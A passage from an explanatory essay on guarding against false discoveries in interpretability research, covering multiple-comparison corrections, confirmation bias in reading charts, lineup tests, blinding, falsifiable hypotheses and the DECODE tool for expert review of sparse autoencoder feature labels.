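The correction ranks comparisons from lowest to highest p-value and accepts every one up to the last that falls below its threshold. Suppose a student reports five insights, and the lowest p-value is 0.005. With five comparisons, the threshold for that insight is 0.01, so it passes. If the student also made 22 comparisons without reporting them, the total is 27 and the threshold falls to 0.0019. The same insight now fails, unless enough of the other comparisons also have low p-values. Researchers who keep no record of the dashboards they rejected can't make this correction. But they can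 usually run the model on new text, so testing on new data is easier for them than for scientists who have to collect each observation.

People can partly correct for multiple comparisons without a formal procedure. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave participants an exploration task with payments that rewarded caution when there were many comparisons. With some displays of uncertainty, participants made fewer false discoveries than they would have without any correction, though a statistical procedure did better.

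### Reading a chart with a belief in mind

Even an impartial viewer can see false patterns that arise by chance, and prior beliefs affect which patterns people accept. Li, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested the effect of prior beliefs with 1,080 people and charts designed to be ambiguous, each a grid of 25 bars. In earlier trials, about half the viewers had said the bars generally rose from left to right, and the other half had said they fell.

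Participants first rated their agreement with a statement, such as one in favor of mandatory COVID-19 vaccination. They then saw a chart and rated how strongly it supported or refuted the statement. The bias score could range from −100 to 100 and was positive if this rating leaned toward the person's earlier opinion. It averaged 18.6 when the chart had no caption, 26.0 when a caption supported the person's opinion, and 12.0 when a caption opposed it. Each additional 10 points of prior conviction was associated with another 4.7 points of bias.

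Some participants may have repeated their opinion instead of judging the chart. That would inflate all three averages but wouldn't easily explain the differences between them, because the researchers assigned captions at random. The captions described patterns in only part of the chart, so one chart could have a supporting caption about one row and an opposing caption about another. An automated label on a feature dashboard could similarly draw attention to the examples that fit it.

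A display can also draw attention to contrary evidence. In *A Crowdsourced Study of Visual Strategies for Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, Chuanromanee and Metoyer (2022) told each of 540 people that a book proposal was either strong or weak, then asked them to choose the four most useful of eight pieces of evidence. The researchers had rated how well each piece supported the claim, from 1 (least) to 7 (most), with 4 as neutral. The chosen evidence had an average rating of 4.90 with plain text and 4.54 when the display highlighted only the evidence against the claim, which is about 40% closer to neutral. Four other displays, including a color scale and a radar chart, had no significant effect. The result needs replication because the study made five comparisons and the smallest p-value was about 0.01.

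Some researchers think the field makes too much of such biases. Baigelenov, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Are Cognitive Biases as Important as they Seem for Data Visualization?*, reviewed 112 papers and classified 71 as largely negative about human judgment and only three as reasonably balanced. They argue that mental shortcuts often work well under uncertainty, and that laboratory tasks can encourage mistakes. This is a good reason not to treat every shortcut as a defect, but counting papers by tone doesn't measure how large the biases are.

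*Trust Your Gut* (Koonchanok, Papka and Reda, 2024) provides experimental support for intuition. Participants saw small random samples and then estimated the relationship between two quantities, such as time on social media and hours of sleep. They were generally less accurate than statistical models that used the same data, but often more accurate when the sample was unusually misleading, because they discounted results that seemed implausible.

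That advantage depends on sound intuitions. The experiment ensured that participants' intuitions would usually be sound, because the researchers had set the "true" relationships by averaging the beliefs of 61 other crowdworkers. An expert's hunch about a familiar kind of circuit may deserve some trust, but nobody has shown that intuitions about unfamiliar features are similarly accurate.

### Hiding the real picture among false ones

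Buja, Cook and colleagues proposed the lineup test in 2009, and Wickham, Cook and colleagues developed it further in *Graphical Inference for Infovis* (2010). The test works like a police lineup. A program places the real plot at random among 19 null plots, which are made from data that lack the suspected pattern. Someone who hasn't seen the real plot then picks the one that looks most different. If the real plot is no different from the others, the chance of picking it is 1 in 20, or 5%.

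More viewers make the test stronger. If three people choose independently, the chance that at least two of them pick the real plot by luck is:

3 × (1/20)² × (19/20) + (1/20)³ ≈ 0.7%

The calculation could be too optimistic if all three viewers see the same null plots, because they may be drawn to the same odd-looking one. The test also doesn't remove the problem of multiple comparisons. If one viewer does a separate lineup for each of 200 features that have no real pattern, we should expect 10 correct picks by chance.

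The main difficulty with lineups is making suitable null plots, which Koonchanok and colleagues point out must be realistic enough to compare with the real data. If a researcher hid a feature dashboard among 19 sets of random passages, picking it out would show only that its passages resemble one another more than random text does. This would be a weak test, because the top examples for random directions in BERT had patterns about as often as those for neurons. Using dashboards for 19 random directions in the same layer would test whether the feature stands out from arbitrary mixtures of neurons, which is closer to what researchers usually want to know.

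A lineup takes more work than a single dashboard because someone has to generate and view 20. It also needs new viewers, since the researcher who found the pattern would recognize the real dashboard. A lineup therefore makes most sense for a picture that will support a published claim.

### Blinding, predictions and wider samples

Blinded annotation is simpler. Someone mixes real examples with controls and removes the labels, and annotators judge each set without knowing which kind it is. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this in the BERT study, which is how they could measure false patterns. Blinding kept the annotators from treating the real sets more generously, though they still saw patterns in random sentences. The study had no group that knew which sets were real, so it doesn't show how much difference blinding made. Blinding mainly requires a second person's time and extra time to judge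 the controls.

Writing down a prediction before looking at the result takes only a few minutes. Koonchanok and colleagues cite their earlier experiment, in which analysts who were asked to state their expectations first made fewer false discoveries because they were more alert to spurious charts. However, Li and colleagues found more bias among people with stronger beliefs, so committing to a prediction might also make someone defend it. Researchers should therefore include in the prediction what would count against it. For example, before opening the dashboard, a researcher might predict that a basketball feature will activate on at least 15 of 20 new basketball passages and on no more than 2 of 20 passages about legal courts.

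Sampling from the whole activation range also takes little effort, because a tool can do it automatically. DECODE sorts a feature's activating examples into four groups by strength and shows some from each. The imaginary unit's strongest 300 activations out of 10,000 are on basketball, and the rest are on legal cases. If a tool draws five passages from each quarter of the range, all 15 from the lower three quarters will be about legal cases, so it should be obvious that calling it a basketball unit is a mistake.

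But this sample can miss the basketball passages. They make up only 12% of the strongest quarter, so the chance that none of the five examples from that quarter is about basketball is 0.88⁵, or 53%. A dashboard should therefore show the strongest examples as well as a sample from the full range. Neither shows whether the label is too broad, so the researcher also has to test new passages that fit the label.

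### From a hunch to a strong hypothesis

These checks work best with a claim that is precise enough to be proven wrong. Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research has relied too much on intuition, in part because an evocative picture can make people feel they understand a network whether or not the picture is accurate. They consider intuition essential for finding good questions, but they object to researchers stopping there.

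Class selectivity is the tendency of a neuron to respond much more to some classes of image than to others. Leavitt and Morcos trained image networks with a penalty against class selectivity and found that the networks could lose much of it without becoming less accurate, and some improved. A network may therefore not need neurons that respond mainly to cats, even though such neurons look important. Switching off neurons in a trained network could not have shown this, because that network had learned to work with those neurons in place.

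They illustrate how to improve a hypothesis with four versions of a claim about selective neurons:

| Strength | Claim | What is wrong or right with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to refute |
| Weak | If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons | Finding some doesn't show that the network needs them |
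| Average | If accuracy depends on selectivity, ablating selective neurons should lower it | A clear experiment could prove it wrong |
| Strong | Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to their selectivity | It predicts where the damage will occur and how large it will be |

The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, so the experiment can favor one explanation over another. If the network relies more on combinations of neurons than on single ones, removing a curve direction spread across many neurons should do more damage than ablating single neurons. This version still uses ablation, so it has the limitation that Leavitt and Morcos identified. Ablation can show what a trained network depends on, but not whether a network has to learn selective neurons.

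Their advice is to be more skeptical the more intuitive a picture feels, or in their phrase to "question their 'wow'". They recommend comparing pictures with a baseline, showing where an example falls in the full distribution, replacing visual impressions with measurements where possible, and testing with people any method meant to inform them.

Researchers have since adopted much of this, though unevenly. Controls with random networks or random features have become more common, as have interventions that test a circuit diagram's predictions. Some studies of automated labels now measure how often a feature fails to activate on texts that fit the label. Blinding is less established, even though it takes little effort. Published case studies still tend to feature successes, though Lindsey and colleagues were unusually open about this.

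### Directing experts to doubtful features

Checking every feature carefully by hand would take too long, so DECODE tries to choose the features that most need a human check. The study used 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models had written a label for each feature, and three automated scores measured how well each label worked.

An expert using DECODE first compares similar features to see whether they divide a concept arbitrarily, then judges whether the labels fit the examples. If they don't, the expert decides whether the labeling models missed a pattern or the feature has no coherent pattern. The tool suggests typical cases first, then cases where its classifier's output is uncertain, and finally cases where different classifiers give different results. The classifier learns from the expert's decisions and uses them to classify the remaining features.

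Three experts with one to three years of interpretability research experience each spent about two hours on this. One of them noticed that a feature activated on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while a similar feature activated on "state". Each label looked sound on its own, and the expert could see the gap only by comparing the two features. The S feature that skipped "short" had a similar gap.

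After the classifier extended the experts' decisions, 45–51% of the features in each of the three sessions were rated as well explained and 43–46% as having no coherent pattern. If these ratings are right, most of the failures come from the sparse autoencoder's features, and better labels wouldn't fix them. But each expert assigned a final category to only 85 to 106 features, so the classifier assigned nearly all of the ratings.

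To check accuracy, the developers built a reference set from the 233 features to which at least one expert had assigned a final category. They measured macro-F1, which calculates an F1 score for each of the five categories and averages them:

| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, extended by the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50–0.54 |
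| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| Only the features that one expert judged personally | 0.60–0.65 |
| Only the features that the classifier filled in | 0.23–0.29 |

Most of the rise from about 0.4 to 0.62 came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human decisions, not from experts correcting one another. Each feature in the reference set had been judged by at least one of the three experts, so combining their work supplied a human decision wherever a session had only the classifier's guess. This produced a net gain of 158 correct decisions, summed over the three sessions, while majority voting produced a net gain of only 9. The combined score is no better than a single expert's score on the features they judged personally. It is also weak evidence of accuracy on the other 98.6% of the features, which no expert categorized. The classifier may do better on those than on the reference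 set, which contains many difficult cases because the tool had selected them for review.

The reference set can serve as a standard for comparison, but it is not independent ground truth. One of DECODE's developers settled the final answers after consulting a language model's reasoning, though without seeing the experts' decisions.

The experts caught more of the features without a coherent pattern than the system did using automated scores alone. With only the scores, the system identified 10% of these features and called 58% of them well explained, while the experts identified 67–87% in their individual sessions. The experts were also stricter with well-explained features, recognizing 55–75% of them, compared with 84% for the scores alone.

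The order in which the experts looked at the evidence may also have mattered. One expert read a summary of the labels before the examples. For one feature the summary was "missing", and the expert found few matches and marked the labels as inadequate, then reversed the decision on noticing that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea. This expert made three such reversals, while the other two, who formed their own view from the examples first, made none. DECODE's developers recommend that tools show the examples before the labels. This is easy to do and fits what Li and colleagues found about captions, but a difference among three people is weak evidence.

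Building the reference set took about eight hours, or roughly two minutes per feature. At that pace, one person would need about 560 hours to check all 16,384 features in this single layer.
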